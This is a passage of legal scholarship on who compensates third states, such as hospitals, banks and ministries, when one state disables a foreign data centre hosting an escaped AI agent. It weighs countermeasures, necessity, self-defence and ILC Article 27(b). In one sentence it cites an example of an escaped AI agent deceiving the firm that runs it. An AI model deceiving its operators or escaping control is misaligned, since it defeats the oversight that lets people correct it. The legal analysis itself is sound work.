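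Mexico lost both cases, so the disagreement did not change who won, but it could matter a great deal to the owner of a disabled data centre. If a host-state company has treaty-protected investments in the acting state, the acting state could use its dispute with the host state as a defence against the company under the reasoning in *Archer Daniels Midland*, but not under the reasoning in *Corn Products*.

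A company from the user state is better placed, because it should win this point under either decision. If the right belongs to the company, the countermeasure cannot override it. If the right belongs to the company's state, a countermeasure against the host state does not excuse a breach towards that innocent state. The disagreement between the decisions would matter to user-state companies only if their own government had done wrong, for example because the user state was also the origin state and had deliberately released the AI system. Neither decision helps the bank in the example, because it has no investment in the acting state.

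Article 50 of the ILC Articles forbids countermeasures that affect obligations for the protection of fundamental human rights, so the patient's family does not need to rely on *Corn Products*. The family must still show that the acting state owed human rights duties to a person in another country. If it can show this, the host state's misconduct does not defeat the claim.

### Blaming the wrong state

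A state that takes a countermeasure on its own assessment of the facts does so at its own risk. If the host state turns out to have done nothing wrong, the acting state has committed a wrongful act and owes the host state reparation, even if it sincerely believed there was a breach. The commission warns against reading the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration (1978), between the United States and France, as accepting that an unjustified belief in a breach would have been enough.

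Governments know how easy it is to blame the wrong state. Brazil points out that attackers can disguise a cyber operation so that the victim retaliates against an innocent party. Norway suggests that a state in doubt should prefer retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts. Canada asks only for reasonable grounds to believe that the other state was responsible. That standard may describe how much evidence a state needs before acting, without excusing a state that turns out to be wrong. This risk is probably greater with an escaped AI agent. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent deceives the firm that runs it, and the government of the country where it runs may know even less.

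This error helps user states less than one might expect. If the acting state learns on day six that the host state had never heard of the AI system, the host state now has a claim, but the ministry's claim is no stronger than before, because the countermeasure never excused the breach of its rights. The bank still lacks a right. At most, it might benefit indirectly if the data centre's operator owes its customers damages under their contracts and the host state includes that sum in its own claim. Cloud contracts often cap such damages, so the amount could be small.

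A user state should therefore avoid arguing about whether the host state did wrong. Its claim does not depend on that question, and a court might be unable to decide it. The *Corn Products* tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction to judge the United States, which was not a party to the case. The host state would likewise not be a party to a case between the user state and the acting state.

### Pleading necessity towards the user state

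Since a countermeasure does not excuse a breach of the user state's rights, the acting state needs a second defence to avoid full reparation, and necessity is the obvious choice. The ILC Articles do not stop a state from relying on different defences against different states, and the *Corn Products* tribunal recognised that a countermeasure may excuse the breach of one obligation without affecting another.

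Pleas of countermeasure and necessity require different evidence and can conflict. A countermeasure is supposed to make the host state act, which implies that the host state could have stopped the AI system itself, while a plea of necessity implies that only the takedown would have worked. The acting state can reconcile them by showing that the host state was able to act but refused, and that the danger left no time to persuade it. This is harder to show if the acting state never asked the host state to act.

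The pleas may also stop applying on different days. The commission accepts that countermeasures may continue after the original wrong has stopped, to obtain reparation, although Denmark's published position allows them only while the illegal acts continue. On the commission's view, the acting state could keep the data centre offline on days five to nine if the host state had not yet paid for the damage the AI system had done. It could not plead necessity for those days, because the danger had passed.

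Suppose that, for every loss in the example, the takedown breached a right of the user state. If the acting state could rely only on a countermeasure, it would owe the whole €66 million. If it could also prove necessity for the first four days, it would still owe full reparation for the €30 million lost on days five to nine. Any payment for the €24 million lost in those first four days would depend on Article 27(b), and any payment for the ministry's €12 million would depend on when the takedown destroyed the files.

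### Whether Article 27(b) covers countermeasures

Article 27(b) leaves open whether compensation is due after a successful defence, and it applies to every defence in its chapter, including countermeasures. James Crawford, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, had proposed a narrower clause. His draft provided for compensation in cases of distress (breaking a rule to save lives in one's care) and necessity, according to the commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999). A month later, the drafting committee presented a clause that covered any defence "under this Chapter". The commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999) shows that the committee had not yet dealt with the article on countermeasures, so the wording is weak evidence that anyone wanted wrongdoers or bystanders to be compensated for countermeasures.

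Compensating the host state would make little sense, since a state that had to compensate the wrongdoer for a countermeasure would have no means of pressuring it. The user state has a better argument. In its commentary on Article 27, the commission explains that without the possibility of compensation, a state might shift the cost of defending its own interests onto "an innocent third State". The bank's government could argue that the takedown shifted such a cost onto it.

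However, the commission also says that third parties without individual rights cannot complain about a countermeasure. The user state could try to reconcile the two statements by arguing that it is only asking who should bear a loss, not alleging a wrong. But Article 27(b) does not oblige anyone to pay, and the commentary refers to states "directly affected", while it describes the bankrupt companies' losses as indirect. Article 27(b) therefore probably adds nothing for a user state whose rights were not breached. A state whose rights were breached does not need the article, because the countermeasure leaves its claim to full reparation intact.

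### Self-defence and the missing limit in Article 21

If the acting state bombs the data centre, it will have to plead self-defence instead, which requires an armed attack. An AI system that causes deaths by disabling a power grid might meet that requirement, but one that only steals data would not. If nobody directs the system, it is less clear who the attacker is. Some governments accept self-defence against private groups when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop them, and others reject it. Applying that doctrine to a system that acts on its own would extend it further.

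If a plea of self-defence succeeds, the user state's position is less certain than under a countermeasure. Article 22, on countermeasures, expressly excuses an act only towards the state that did wrong. Article 21, on self-defence, has no such limit. It removes the wrongfulness of "an act of a State" if the act is a lawful measure of self-defence. Read literally, this excuses the act towards every state, but the commission's commentary describes the essential effect as one between the defending state and the attacker, and leaves open all questions about third states.

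The International Law Commission left this gap deliberately. Japan had asked for the commentary to safeguard the rights of third states affected by self-defence or countermeasures, according to a summary of governments' comments published by the United Nations. The commission did this for countermeasures. On self-defence, Crawford told the commission in 1999 that the primary rules already covered injury to third states adequately, and he saw no room for compensation in such cases unless those rules provided for it.

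The acting state can rely on a distinction that the United Kingdom raised in the same debate. Killing in self-defence is lawful, whereas killing in a fit of insanity is unlawful even though the killer may be excused. If self-defence makes the takedown lawful rather than merely excused, the acting state has done nothing for which it could owe reparation. The user state can reply that an attack justifies harm only to the attacker, and that it attacked nobody. On balance, the commentary slightly supports the user state, but far less securely than the clear statement on countermeasures does.

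Under Crawford's approach, the user state has to go back to the primary rules. The most relevant ones come from the law of neutrality, which governs states that stay out of a war. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its opinion on nuclear weapons (1996) that neutrality applies in all international armed conflicts. Its central protection, the inviolability of neutral territory, helps the user state if a missile lands there, but not if a service from abroad stops.

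A closer case arose from the Spanish-American War of 1898, when American naval forces cut telegraph cables at Manila that belonged to a British company. Britain, which was neutral, claimed compensation. A tribunal rejected the claim in 1923 because it regarded cutting an enemy's communications as a lawful act of war and found no rule that entitled the neutral owner to payment. A customer who merely used the cables would have had an even weaker claim than their owner.

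Article 54 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 sets a more generous rule for a narrow case. An occupying army may seize or destroy submarine cables between occupied and neutral territory only if absolutely necessary, and it must restore them and settle compensation when peace is made. A user state could cite this rule to show that compensation for lawful damage to a shared communications link is workable. It could not easily rely on the rule directly, because a data centre is not a submarine cable and the acting state does not occupy the host state.

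A state acting in lawful self-defence still has some duties. The commentary on Article 21 mentions humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and human rights that states may never suspend. If the takedown takes place in an armed conflict, the state must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A takedown that it knew would disable hospital systems in several countries could fail that test, and self-defence would then not justify the breach.

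*Patrick Mitchell v. Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2006) contains one helpful remark about compensation after a war-related defence. The committee reviewing the arbitral award said that even if a state of war had made Congo's measures against an American investor lawful, Congo might still have owed compensation, though the amount might have been different. It quoted Article 27 in support. The remark did not decide the case, and it concerned a man whom the state had directly dispossessed, so it is more useful to the owner of the servers than to the hospital that rented space on them.

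### Action ordered by the Security Council

The Security Council can order or authorise a takedown if it finds a threat to international peace. Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of "means of communication" among the measures short of force. Crawford stressed in 1999 that such measures are not countermeasures, and the ILC Articles do not affect the Charter's rules. The user state therefore cannot assume that the protection for third states in Article 49 of the ILC Articles, or the reservation in Article 27(b), applies to such a takedown.

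Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. An acting state carrying out a Council decision could use this to set aside, for example, a telecommunications treaty with the user state. The article mentions only agreements, so its effect on customary rules such as sovereignty is debatable. It is also unclear how far the article covers a state that the Council permits, but does not oblige, to act. In 2007, the House of Lords applied Article 103 to an authorisation in *Al-Jedda*, a case about detention in Iraq. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights decided the same man's case in his favour, because it would not presume that the Council meant states to violate human rights unless it used clear language. A resolution that simply authorised "all necessary means" against an AI system might therefore leave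 the patient's rights intact.

Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, which is unrelated to Article 50 of the ILC Articles, a state that faces special economic problems because of Security Council measures has a right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation. After the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, 21 states asked for help under this article, and the Council's sanctions committee appealed to other governments and organisations to assist them. The commission that the Council set up in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait did not accept losses caused by the trade embargo as a basis for payment.

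A user state might not even qualify for consultation. Article 50 of the Charter covers measures "against any state", but the Council might direct a takedown at an AI system or a private company instead. The failure of one hospital network may also not amount to a special economic problem for a whole country.

The user state's best argument may be that the acting state exceeded its mandate. If the resolution authorised the shutdown only until the danger ended, it would not cover days five to nine. Without another defence for that period, the acting state would owe full reparation for any part of the €30 million that resulted from a breach of the user state's rights.

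## When the takedown is defended as necessity

Necessity is the most dangerous defence for a user state because, if it succeeds, it can excuse a breach of that state's own rights. A countermeasure cannot excuse a breach of an innocent state's rights. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25 in the United Nations collection, a plea of necessity does not depend on the other state's prior conduct. The acting state therefore does not have to show that the host state did wrong, prove who controlled the AI system or accuse the user state of anything.

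States seldom succeed with a plea of necessity. Under Article 25, a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets every condition. The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which arose after Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube. The International Court of Justice accepted that necessity is part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea on the facts. It added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. If the acting state fails to meet any of them, a user state whose rights were breached can claim full reparation and need not rely on Article 27(b), under which compensation is uncertain. A user state should therefore challenge the necessity defence first.

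### Conditions that a user state can attack

A plea of necessity requires that the takedown was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Any lawful alternative defeats the plea, even if it would have cost more or been less convenient, and the Commission counts cooperation with other states or through international organisations as an alternative. The acting state must therefore have tried, or had good reason to rule out, the milder responses that Colgan and colleagues describe, such as voluntary disconnection or a shutdown by the operator.

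The plea also does not cover conduct that goes beyond what was strictly necessary. Suppose closing the network links would have stopped the AI system, but the acting state also wiped the disks. Necessity might then excuse the outage but not the destruction of the tax ministry's files.

The rules on evidence are more favourable to the acting state. It has to establish the peril objectively, and fear that something might happen is not enough. But it can still plead necessity despite some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril. Unlike a state that takes a countermeasure, a state that pleads necessity may keep its defence even if the AI system later proves less dangerous than the evidence suggested.

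A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. Hungary's plea failed partly because it had helped to bring about the situation by its own acts and omissions. This condition matters most if the acting state is also the origin state, since its government may have contributed by funding the system or ignoring warnings about it. One state could plausibly be both, because the countries with the leading AI developers also have some of the most capable cyber forces.

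Necessity is a poor defence for a missile strike, since the International Law Commission did not intend it for conduct that other rules already govern, above all the use of force. Yet the best-known case resembling a takedown involved bombing. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill oil. After other attempts had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It stressed the extreme danger but offered no legal justification, and no state protested. Britain had destroyed foreign property beyond its borders to stop a danger from spreading, much as the acting state does in a takedown. But nobody relied on the wreck for services, as hospitals in other countries may rely on AI hosting, so the incident offers little guidance on bystanders.

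### Whether a disabled hospital defeats the defence

Under Article 25(1)(b), the act must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the states to which the acting state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. This condition gives third states their most direct protection, but it covers a user state individually only if the acting state owed that state an obligation. If the takedown breached only the host state's rights, the hospital's interests count, at most, as part of the international community's.

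If the user state has such a right, it must then show that the hospital's work is one of its essential interests. The Commission says this depends on the circumstances, and its examples of interests states have tried to protect include the safety of a civilian population. In its 2019 statement on cyber operations, the Netherlands regarded the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. Germany said in 2021 that the protection of certain critical infrastructure may be one. Both governments were describing what a state may act to protect, but Article 25 uses the same term for the interests on both sides. An acting state that calls its own power grid essential can therefore hardly deny that another country's health service is essential too.

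Serious impairment is harder to prove. In the worked example, one hospital loses its records for nine days and one patient dies. In a large country, the health service would keep working, and a tribunal would probably find that the state's interest had suffered, but not seriously. The answer could change if the data centre held the whole country's patient records, or if the hospital was the only one on an island. The same outage might defeat the plea against a small state but not against a large one, because the acting state owes its obligations to each user state separately. No decision on a takedown confirms this inference.

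It is also unclear how strictly to read the condition. On its wording, serious impairment defeats the plea, however great the danger averted. But the Commission's commentary restates the condition as a comparison, in which the interest that the acting state protects must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. Suppose that a takedown saves the water supply of a million people but closes a neighbour's hospitals for four days, and 20 patients die. The plea fails on the strict reading, and the acting state owes full reparation, but it probably succeeds on the comparative reading.

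The text better supports the strict reading, and the Court repeated the condition in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* without turning it into a comparison. However, the Court also affirmed in that judgment that the other state's countervailing interest must be taken into account, which an acting state could cite in support of the softer reading. Governments might resist a rule that makes an act unlawful when it saves far more people than it harms. But a government facing a catastrophe would probably act anyway, so the strict reading would mostly affect payment.

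Either way, the condition has an awkward consequence, because a user state whose health service broke down can defeat the defence and claim for all its losses, while one whose hospital managed with paper records faces a valid defence and may receive nothing. A user state therefore has good reason to collect evidence of cancelled operations and diverted ambulances across the country, as well as the hospital's accounts. The ministry can make a similar argument if it could not collect taxes for months. The bank's loss almost certainly does not meet this test.

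### When the danger ends

If the defence succeeds, Article 27 determines what remains of the user state's claim. Under Article 27(a), the obligation revives when the danger ends, and the words "and to the extent" cover a danger that recedes gradually. If engineers had confined the AI system to one hall of the data centre by day three, the acting state would have had to let the other halls restart then, even though the emergency continued until day four.

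In the worked example, whether this gives the user state full reparation for breaches on days five to nine depends on what the acting state was doing on those days. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a completed act does not become a continuing breach merely because its effects last. If the acting state held the network links closed until day nine, it was failing to comply from day five onwards. If it cut the power once, left on day one and had no further control, it could argue that the operator's slow restart was a late effect of a justified act. Compensation for all nine days would then depend on Article 27(b).

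A user state should therefore find out who controlled the site on each day and who could have ended the outage. The acting state may also ask for a reasonable period to restart the site safely, since the Commission accepts that the parties may have to settle how performance resumes. That would explain a delay of some hours but would less easily explain a delay of five days.

### What Article 27(b) leaves open

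Three paragraphs of commentary explain the reservation in Article 27(b), and each gives the user state less than a first reading suggests.

According to paragraph 4, "material loss" is narrower than damage elsewhere in the ILC Articles and concerns only the adjustment of losses between the parties. The hospital's extra costs and the ministry's lost data fit the term well. Medical bills or lost earnings might also fit, but the grief of the patient's family does not. It is doubtful that the bank's lost profit qualifies, because Article 27(b), unlike Article 36, does not mention lost profits. An acting state could argue that the narrower term covers only costs.

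In paragraph 5, the Commission discusses shifting costs onto an innocent third state, and a user state fits that description better than almost any other claimant. The Commission calls the possibility of compensation a proper condition, "in certain cases", for relying on a defence. However, the paragraph concerns conduct that "would otherwise be unlawful", so, as with countermeasures, it probably does not help a user state to which the acting state owed no obligation.

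Paragraph 6 does not specify when compensation is payable. The state that pleads the defence is to agree with the affected states on the "possibility and extent" of compensation, so they must negotiate even whether it is paid. The Commission thought the range of situations too wide for detailed rules. This arrangement is weak because the acting state can refuse. A small user state has little to bargain with, and if the acting state denies owing anything, the user state needs a rule from another source that obliges the acting state to pay.

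### Tribunals that favoured payment

The modern arguments about such a rule come mainly from investment arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues a state under a treaty between that state and the investor's home country. After Argentina's financial crisis of the early 2000s, many foreign companies challenged its emergency measures. Argentina pleaded necessity and denied that it would owe compensation if the plea succeeded. Paddeu's *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* examines the resulting awards and later ones involving other states. Most of the tribunals rejected the plea for other reasons, so their statements about compensation usually did not decide the case.

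The user state's best quotation comes from the tribunal's decision in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005). The tribunal understood Argentina to argue that one party to a treaty should bear the entire cost of protecting the other's essential interests, and it rejected this reading of international law. It considered Article 27 the appropriate rule and concluded that, without an agreement between the parties, it had a duty to determine the compensation itself.

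A committee that reviewed the award in 2007 disagreed with this use of Article 27(b), which leaves the question of compensation open and does not require payment. Paddeu counts the error among the reasons for the award's partial annulment. A user state that relied on *CMS* would have to explain why the tribunal's sense of fairness should still be followed despite the criticism of its legal reasoning.

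In 2007, the tribunals in *Enron* and *Sempra* took a similar approach, saying that compensation was a matter for agreement and that, failing agreement, the tribunal hearing the dispute would decide. In *Sempra*, Argentina argued that Article 27(b) could only concern losses after the emergency, but the tribunal replied that the article did not exclude compensation for past events. Neither tribunal explained where its power to order such a payment came from, and neither had to use it, because both rejected the defence.

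The tribunal in *EDF v. Argentina* (2012) went further and made payment part of the defence itself. It required Argentina to have either restored the earlier situation when it could or compensated the investor, and held that it had done neither. Argentina complained that the tribunal had invented this requirement. The committee that reviewed the award in 2016 answered that the requirement was inherent in the concept of necessity, because necessity is temporary.

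Paddeu rejects that inference with an example. State A must deliver ten tonnes of rice to State B on the first day of every month. An emergency prevents it from doing so between 10 February and 15 July. State A must deliver again on 1 August, because the emergency is over. But the fact that the emergency was temporary does not determine whether A must also pay for the five missed deliveries. A's obligation was to deliver rice, and the two states had not agreed that it could pay instead.

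Her objection seems right, and it applies readily to the takedown. The acting state must let the data centre restart on day five, but it does not follow that the state must pay for days one to four. A rule requiring payment for those days must come from a treaty, custom or a general principle of law.

Two other awards help a user state less than they appear to. In *BG Group v. Argentina* (2007), the tribunal thought the investment treaty between the United Kingdom and Argentina could require compensation, but the bank in the worked example has no such treaty to rely on. In *South American Silver v. Bolivia* (2018), the tribunal said necessity did not rule out payment for damage. But Bolivia had taken the investor's property, and the law on expropriation requires compensation anyway.

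### Tribunals that refused it

*LG&E v. Argentina* is the clearest decision against a duty to pay. Unlike most tribunals, this one accepted that Argentina was in a state of necessity, so its ruling on compensation affected the result. In 2006 it held that the investor should bear the losses from that period, and its 2007 damages award excluded them.

The decision is also weak authority on customary law because the tribunal relied on an emergency clause in the investment treaty between Argentina and the United States, though it treated that clause as much the same as the customary defence. It reasoned that because necessity excludes wrongfulness, the state is exempt from liability. Paddeu calls this circular, since the disagreement is about whether a state must pay for an act that is not wrongful.

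In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), the tribunal accepted Argentina's necessity plea and awarded no damages. But it held the investors themselves mainly responsible for the failure of their investment and did not decide whether a state that acts out of necessity must still pay compensation. A state defending a takedown as necessary could cite the result, but the tribunal's reasoning would give it little support.

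Neither side can draw a reliable rule from the awards. They also concern investors who held treaty rights against the state that harmed them, whereas the user state would claim under customary law.

### Paddeu's search for state practice

A rule of custom requires a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the law requires that practice. Paddeu finds that none of the investment tribunals looked for either. Some asserted a duty to compensate, others deduced it from the nature of necessity, and others denied it. She therefore looks for both elements herself in governments' statements on the Commission's drafts, positions that states took in court, and the old cases that tribunals and scholars usually cite.

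She finds views from just over a dozen states, out of nearly 200.

| Position on compensation after necessity | States |
|---|---|
| Expressly accepted that a duty could arise | Germany, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Endorsed Article 27 or its earlier version in general terms | Denmark (for the Nordic countries), Netherlands, Poland |
| Did not rule it out but wanted more specific wording | Austria |
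| Acknowledged a duty in court | Hungary, Slovakia |
| Rejected it when commenting on the drafts | France (for every defence), Chile (for necessity) |
| Rejected it in arbitration | Argentina, Zimbabwe |
| Offered payment, but for property it had taken | Bolivia |

Five states in the table accepted a duty to compensate, or at least its possibility, and four rejected it. General support for Article 27 is weak evidence of states' views, because a government can agree to leave a question open without having an answer to it. Paddeu concludes that the practice is too scarce and inconsistent to establish a rule of custom. If states have expressed any shared legal belief, she writes, it is that no duty exists. The table does not go that far, since open rejection is about as rare as open support.

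The Commission was more favourable to compensation after necessity than governments were. Crawford and an earlier special rapporteur, Roberto Ago, both supported it, as did several members in the debates of 1980. Paddeu accepts that one can fairly read the Commission's work as supportive. But its members avoided an exact rule because there was little practice and the possible cases varied so much. Their opinions carry authority as expert views, but they do not create custom, which comes from states.

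A treaty outside Paddeu's survey supports her doubts. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, states agreed in 1969 on rules for intervening against foreign ships that threaten a coast with oil. A state that intervenes must pay for damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary. The states could have required payment for necessary measures as well, but they did not.

The survey is still useful to a user state because a government will find it harder to dismiss its own words than a disputed rule. The United Kingdom, which denies the rule on sovereignty, accepted in 1998 that compensation might follow a successful plea of necessity. A user state that proved a breach on another ground could quote that statement in negotiations with the United Kingdom. It could not do this with France, which accepts the rule on sovereignty but rejected compensation after any successful defence.

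### The old cases

Supporters of a duty to pay also rely on older disputes. Paddeu examines whether necessity was the reason for payment in those disputes and finds a better explanation in nearly every case.

In April 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice and other goods to Bordeaux. A London court ordered the sale of the cargo to the British government at the invoice price plus 10%, but the owner wanted the price it would have fetched in Bordeaux. Britain pleaded, among other things, that it was facing a famine. In 1797 an arbitral commission rejected that plea on the facts. One commissioner, William Pinkney, added that Britain might be entitled to make neutrals sell to it, but not on worse terms than they could have obtained elsewhere. His remark is attractive for a user state because it implies that a state entitled to act may still have a duty to compensate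 fully. However, only one of the five commissioners upheld that duty, the remark did not decide the case, and the commission could apply "justice" and "equity" as well as international law.

In December 1837, British forces crossed to the American side of the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. The United States demanded compensation, valuing the property at $5,000, and Britain insisted that it had acted lawfully. The 1842 letter that Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, wrote to settle the matter at first contained a paragraph on compensation. He wrote that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the boat had belonged to a private citizen who used it innocently to carry passengers, but that there could be no question of payment because it belonged in effect to the rebels.

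Ashburton then withdrew the letter and replaced it with one that omitted the paragraph, having thought it "expedient to suppress" the passage. The original survived in the Foreign Office's papers with the words crossed out but legible. A hospital that shared a data centre with a dangerous AI system is much like the innocent passenger boat, so the paragraph would be an excellent precedent if Britain had stood by it. Paddeu points out that Britain did not communicate the paragraph to the United States, paid nothing and wrote only "might perhaps". Lawyers still disagree about whether the incident concerned necessity or self-defence.

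*Orr and Laubenheimer* (1900) arose when a Nicaraguan general seized two tugboats from American banana traders to move troops against an insurrection. The arbitrator stated that a government may use any private property it finds in an emergency but must afterwards pay full compensation, and called this "the law the world over". But Nicaragua had already stopped denying liability, so the arbitrator only had to set the sum. Paddeu suggests another legal basis for payment, the right of angary, which lets a state at war use neutral property if it fully compensates the owner.

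The *Company General of the Orinoco* case (1905) is weaker support for a duty to compensate than it first appears. Venezuela had granted a French company rights over natural resources in territory it believed to be its own. It cancelled the contract when Colombia, which claimed much of the land, threatened force and local people revolted against the company's monopoly. The umpire held that Venezuela's duty of self-preservation overrode the contract and that a duty to compensate the company had replaced it. But he was entitled to decide by equity and good conscience, and apparently did. The payment also fits the ordinary rule that a state must pay for foreign property it expropriates in the public interest.

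After the First World War, Greece housed refugees of Greek origin from Turkey in the homes of its Bulgarian minority. A League of Nations commission reported in 1926 that moving the refugees out would be impossible and thought it fair to compensate the Bulgarian owners. Paddeu finds the argument for a duty to compensate more plausible in this case, because Greece had sacrificed one group's rights to meet another group's urgent need. But the commission spoke of force majeure, which is a different defence, and the two groups' interests were arguably equal, in which case a modern plea of necessity would fail. The payment may have been compensation for expropriation or a political compromise.

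In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary told the Court several times that necessity would not release it from its duty to compensate Slovakia. The Court recorded this concession but did not endorse it as law, and it did not affect the result because Hungary's plea of necessity failed. Slovakia agreed that compensation was a matter of fairness and common sense, but warned that states might buy their way out of their obligations.

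The hospital faces a further difficulty even if one reads these cases more generously than Paddeu does. Most of the claimants had lost their own property, such as a cargo, a pair of tugboats or a home. Slovakia had lost the benefit of a treaty on which it had already spent money. No claimant had merely lost a service because a state had acted against someone else's property. The cases would therefore support the data centre's owner much better than the customers who rented space there.

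### Replies in favour of a duty

Scholars disagree almost as much as tribunals do about whether a state that acts out of necessity must pay compensation. August Reinisch and Christina Binder (2014) and Gebhard Bücheler (2015) argued that international law recognises this duty, relying mainly on the drafting of Article 27(b) and the case law. Bücheler cited the *Neptune* and the *Orinoco* case, and Ryan Manton (2016) also cited the *Neptune* in his Oxford thesis on necessity. Paddeu questions most of this evidence, but a supporter of the duty has several answers.

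One objection is that Paddeu asks for too much state practice. True emergencies are rare, so few states ever have occasion to pay, or refuse to pay, for an act of necessity. She concedes that this rarity may lower the threshold for establishing custom, and that few customary rules would survive a very strict examination. But a lower threshold helps establish a rule mainly when the little practice that exists is consistent, and here it is not.

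A supporter can also use her alternative explanations against her. Angary and expropriation both allow a state to take property in an emergency, and both require it to pay. If the law keeps combining the right to take with a duty to pay, the separate rules may share a common principle. The arbitrators in *Rainbow Warrior* (1990), a dispute between New Zealand and France, quoted a textbook passage that counts against this. It says that a state facing famine may take a foreign ship's cargo for adequate compensation, but under a particular rule rather than a general doctrine of necessity. The pattern is therefore better evidence for a general principle of law than for custom, and such a principle would need support from domestic legal systems.

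Statements against a state's own interest deserve special weight, and Hungary's is the best example. Hungary conceded a duty to pay while pleading necessity itself, whereas Argentina and Zimbabwe denied the duty when they stood to lose money. But Hungary's concession may have been tactical, since it needed the Court to accept a controversial defence and an offer to pay made that defence look less dangerous.

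On the present evidence, Paddeu's argument about custom is the stronger one. She shows only that the evidence does not establish a duty to pay, so the user state has no enforceable claim under this heading. Article 27(b) does not prevent the acting state from paying, however, and a government that refused would have to defend leaving an innocent hospital to cover its own losses.

### A lawful act or an excused wrong

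Much of this dispute depends on whether necessity is a justification, which makes an act lawful, or an excuse, which leaves it wrongful but removes some or all of the consequences. If it is an excuse, the takedown still wronged the user state, though nobody should blame the acting state for it.

If necessity is a justification, a user state needs a separate rule that requires payment for a lawful act. Such rules are exceptional, because the law normally leaves the losses from lawful conduct with whoever suffers them. Paddeu considers necessity a justification because most of the states that support the defence treat it as one and have invoked it as one in court. She also concludes that custom contains no duty to pay, so on her view the user state gets nothing for days one to four unless the acting state agrees to compensate it.

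If necessity is an excuse, the user state no longer needs a separate rule to claim compensation. The acting state has committed a wrongful act and so owes reparation, though the defence limits this to material loss. For breaches on the first four days, the acting state would owe the hospital's and the bank's costs, while the bank's lost profit would remain in dispute. It would probably not owe an apology or damages for grief.

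This second approach explains the wording of Article 27(b) well, but states have not generally supported it. However, when Russia accepted compensation after necessity in 2000, it assumed that the defence exempts a state from responsibility without making the act lawful. The approach also requires a reason why necessity should remove only some consequences when other excuses remove all of them. One possible reason is that the acting state chose to sacrifice someone else's interest, whereas a state facing force majeure had no real choice.

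The Commission's language is ambiguous about whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. Its articles describe necessity as precluding wrongfulness, which suggests a justification, while its commentary on Article 25 refers to the "excuse of necessity". A tribunal that wanted to compensate the hospital could use that ambiguity, but it would depart from how most states understand the defence.

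There are also policy arguments for and against a duty to pay. Such a duty gives the acting state a reason to look for the least harmful method, since it must compensate every hospital it disconnects. Without one, a powerful state can protect itself and leave its neighbours to bear the losses, which is one reason why necessity has a poor reputation in international law. Austria, however, warned that a loosely worded duty could weaken the defences, because a state that must pay for everything gains little from having acted lawfully. A government worried about having to pay compensation might also wait too long before stopping a dangerous system.

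### The question returns to the Commission

The International Law Commission may soon have to decide whether a state that invokes necessity owes compensation, a question it left open in 2001. In 2025 it added compensation for wrongful acts to its programme of work and appointed Mārtiņš Paparinskis as special rapporteur. He delivered his first report in 2026, and the work was still in progress that June, according to the Commission's guide to the project, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*. Paddeu lists him among the scholars who had earlier doubted that a duty to pay after necessity exists.

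The Commission's topic concerns wrongful acts, so it does not obviously include Article 27(b), but Chile wants the article included. In *Intervención de Chile*, Troncoso Repetto (2025) asked the Commission, on Chile's behalf, to specify when compensation is due under Article 27(b) and whether it differs from compensation under Article 36. He described the provision as concerning an "obligation" to compensate even where a defence applies. In 1980 Chile rejected such a duty in cases of necessity, and it is one of the four governments that Paddeu's survey lists as opposed. Its position seems to have changed, although the statement does not mention the earlier one.

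Some members of the Commission agree that the question needs an answer. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, supported Chile's proposal in July 2026 and noted that his colleagues Galindo and Reinisch did too. He argued that leaving payment to agreement made sense between states but does not work in investment arbitration, where a tribunal has to impose a decision. A user state might reply that agreement also works badly between states when one refuses to negotiate.

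These are the views of individual members, and the Commission has not adopted them. Oyarzábal also favoured a safeguard against crippling awards and suggested considering whether a state's legitimate public purpose should affect the sum it owes. A state that had stopped a dangerous AI system would have good reason to cite that suggestion, even if the Commission decided that compensation was due.

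## Arguing from domestic law on lawful harm in an emergency

A user state that cannot prove that customary law requires compensation for harm done out of necessity can still argue for that duty from general principles of law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists these principles as a source of international law separate from treaties and custom, and most of them come from national legal systems. Courts in many countries have had to decide who bears the loss when somebody lawfully destroys another person's property in an emergency, for example by pulling down a house in the path of a fire. If their answers are similar enough, the user state can argue that the same rule binds the acting state.

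Evidence for a general principle of law is easier to find than evidence for custom, because domestic courts hear cases about emergencies far more often than international courts do. A general principle might also require a state to pay for harm it caused without breaching an obligation. Even the bank, which probably cannot show a breach, might then have a claim.

### The test for a general principle

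The current test is in the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), a set of 12 draft conclusions. The Commission adopted them in April 2026 and finished the commentaries in July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The conclusions are not binding, but a tribunal would probably start from them.

A claimant has to show that a principle is common to the various legal systems of the world, which requires a "wide and representative" comparison of national laws and court decisions from different regions. The claimant must then show that the principle is compatible with the international legal system, a step the Commission calls transposition. Oyarzábal explained in *General principles of law* (2025), his statement as chair of the drafting committee, that transposition depends on whether the principle can serve a regulatory function at the international level. States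 do not have to adopt the principle formally.

The test helps a user state in one respect, because governments need only recognise the principle in their own legal systems. The drafters declined to require that they recognise it "as such". The user state can therefore cite French domestic law, one of its best examples, even though France rejected compensation after a successful defence when it commented on the ILC Articles.

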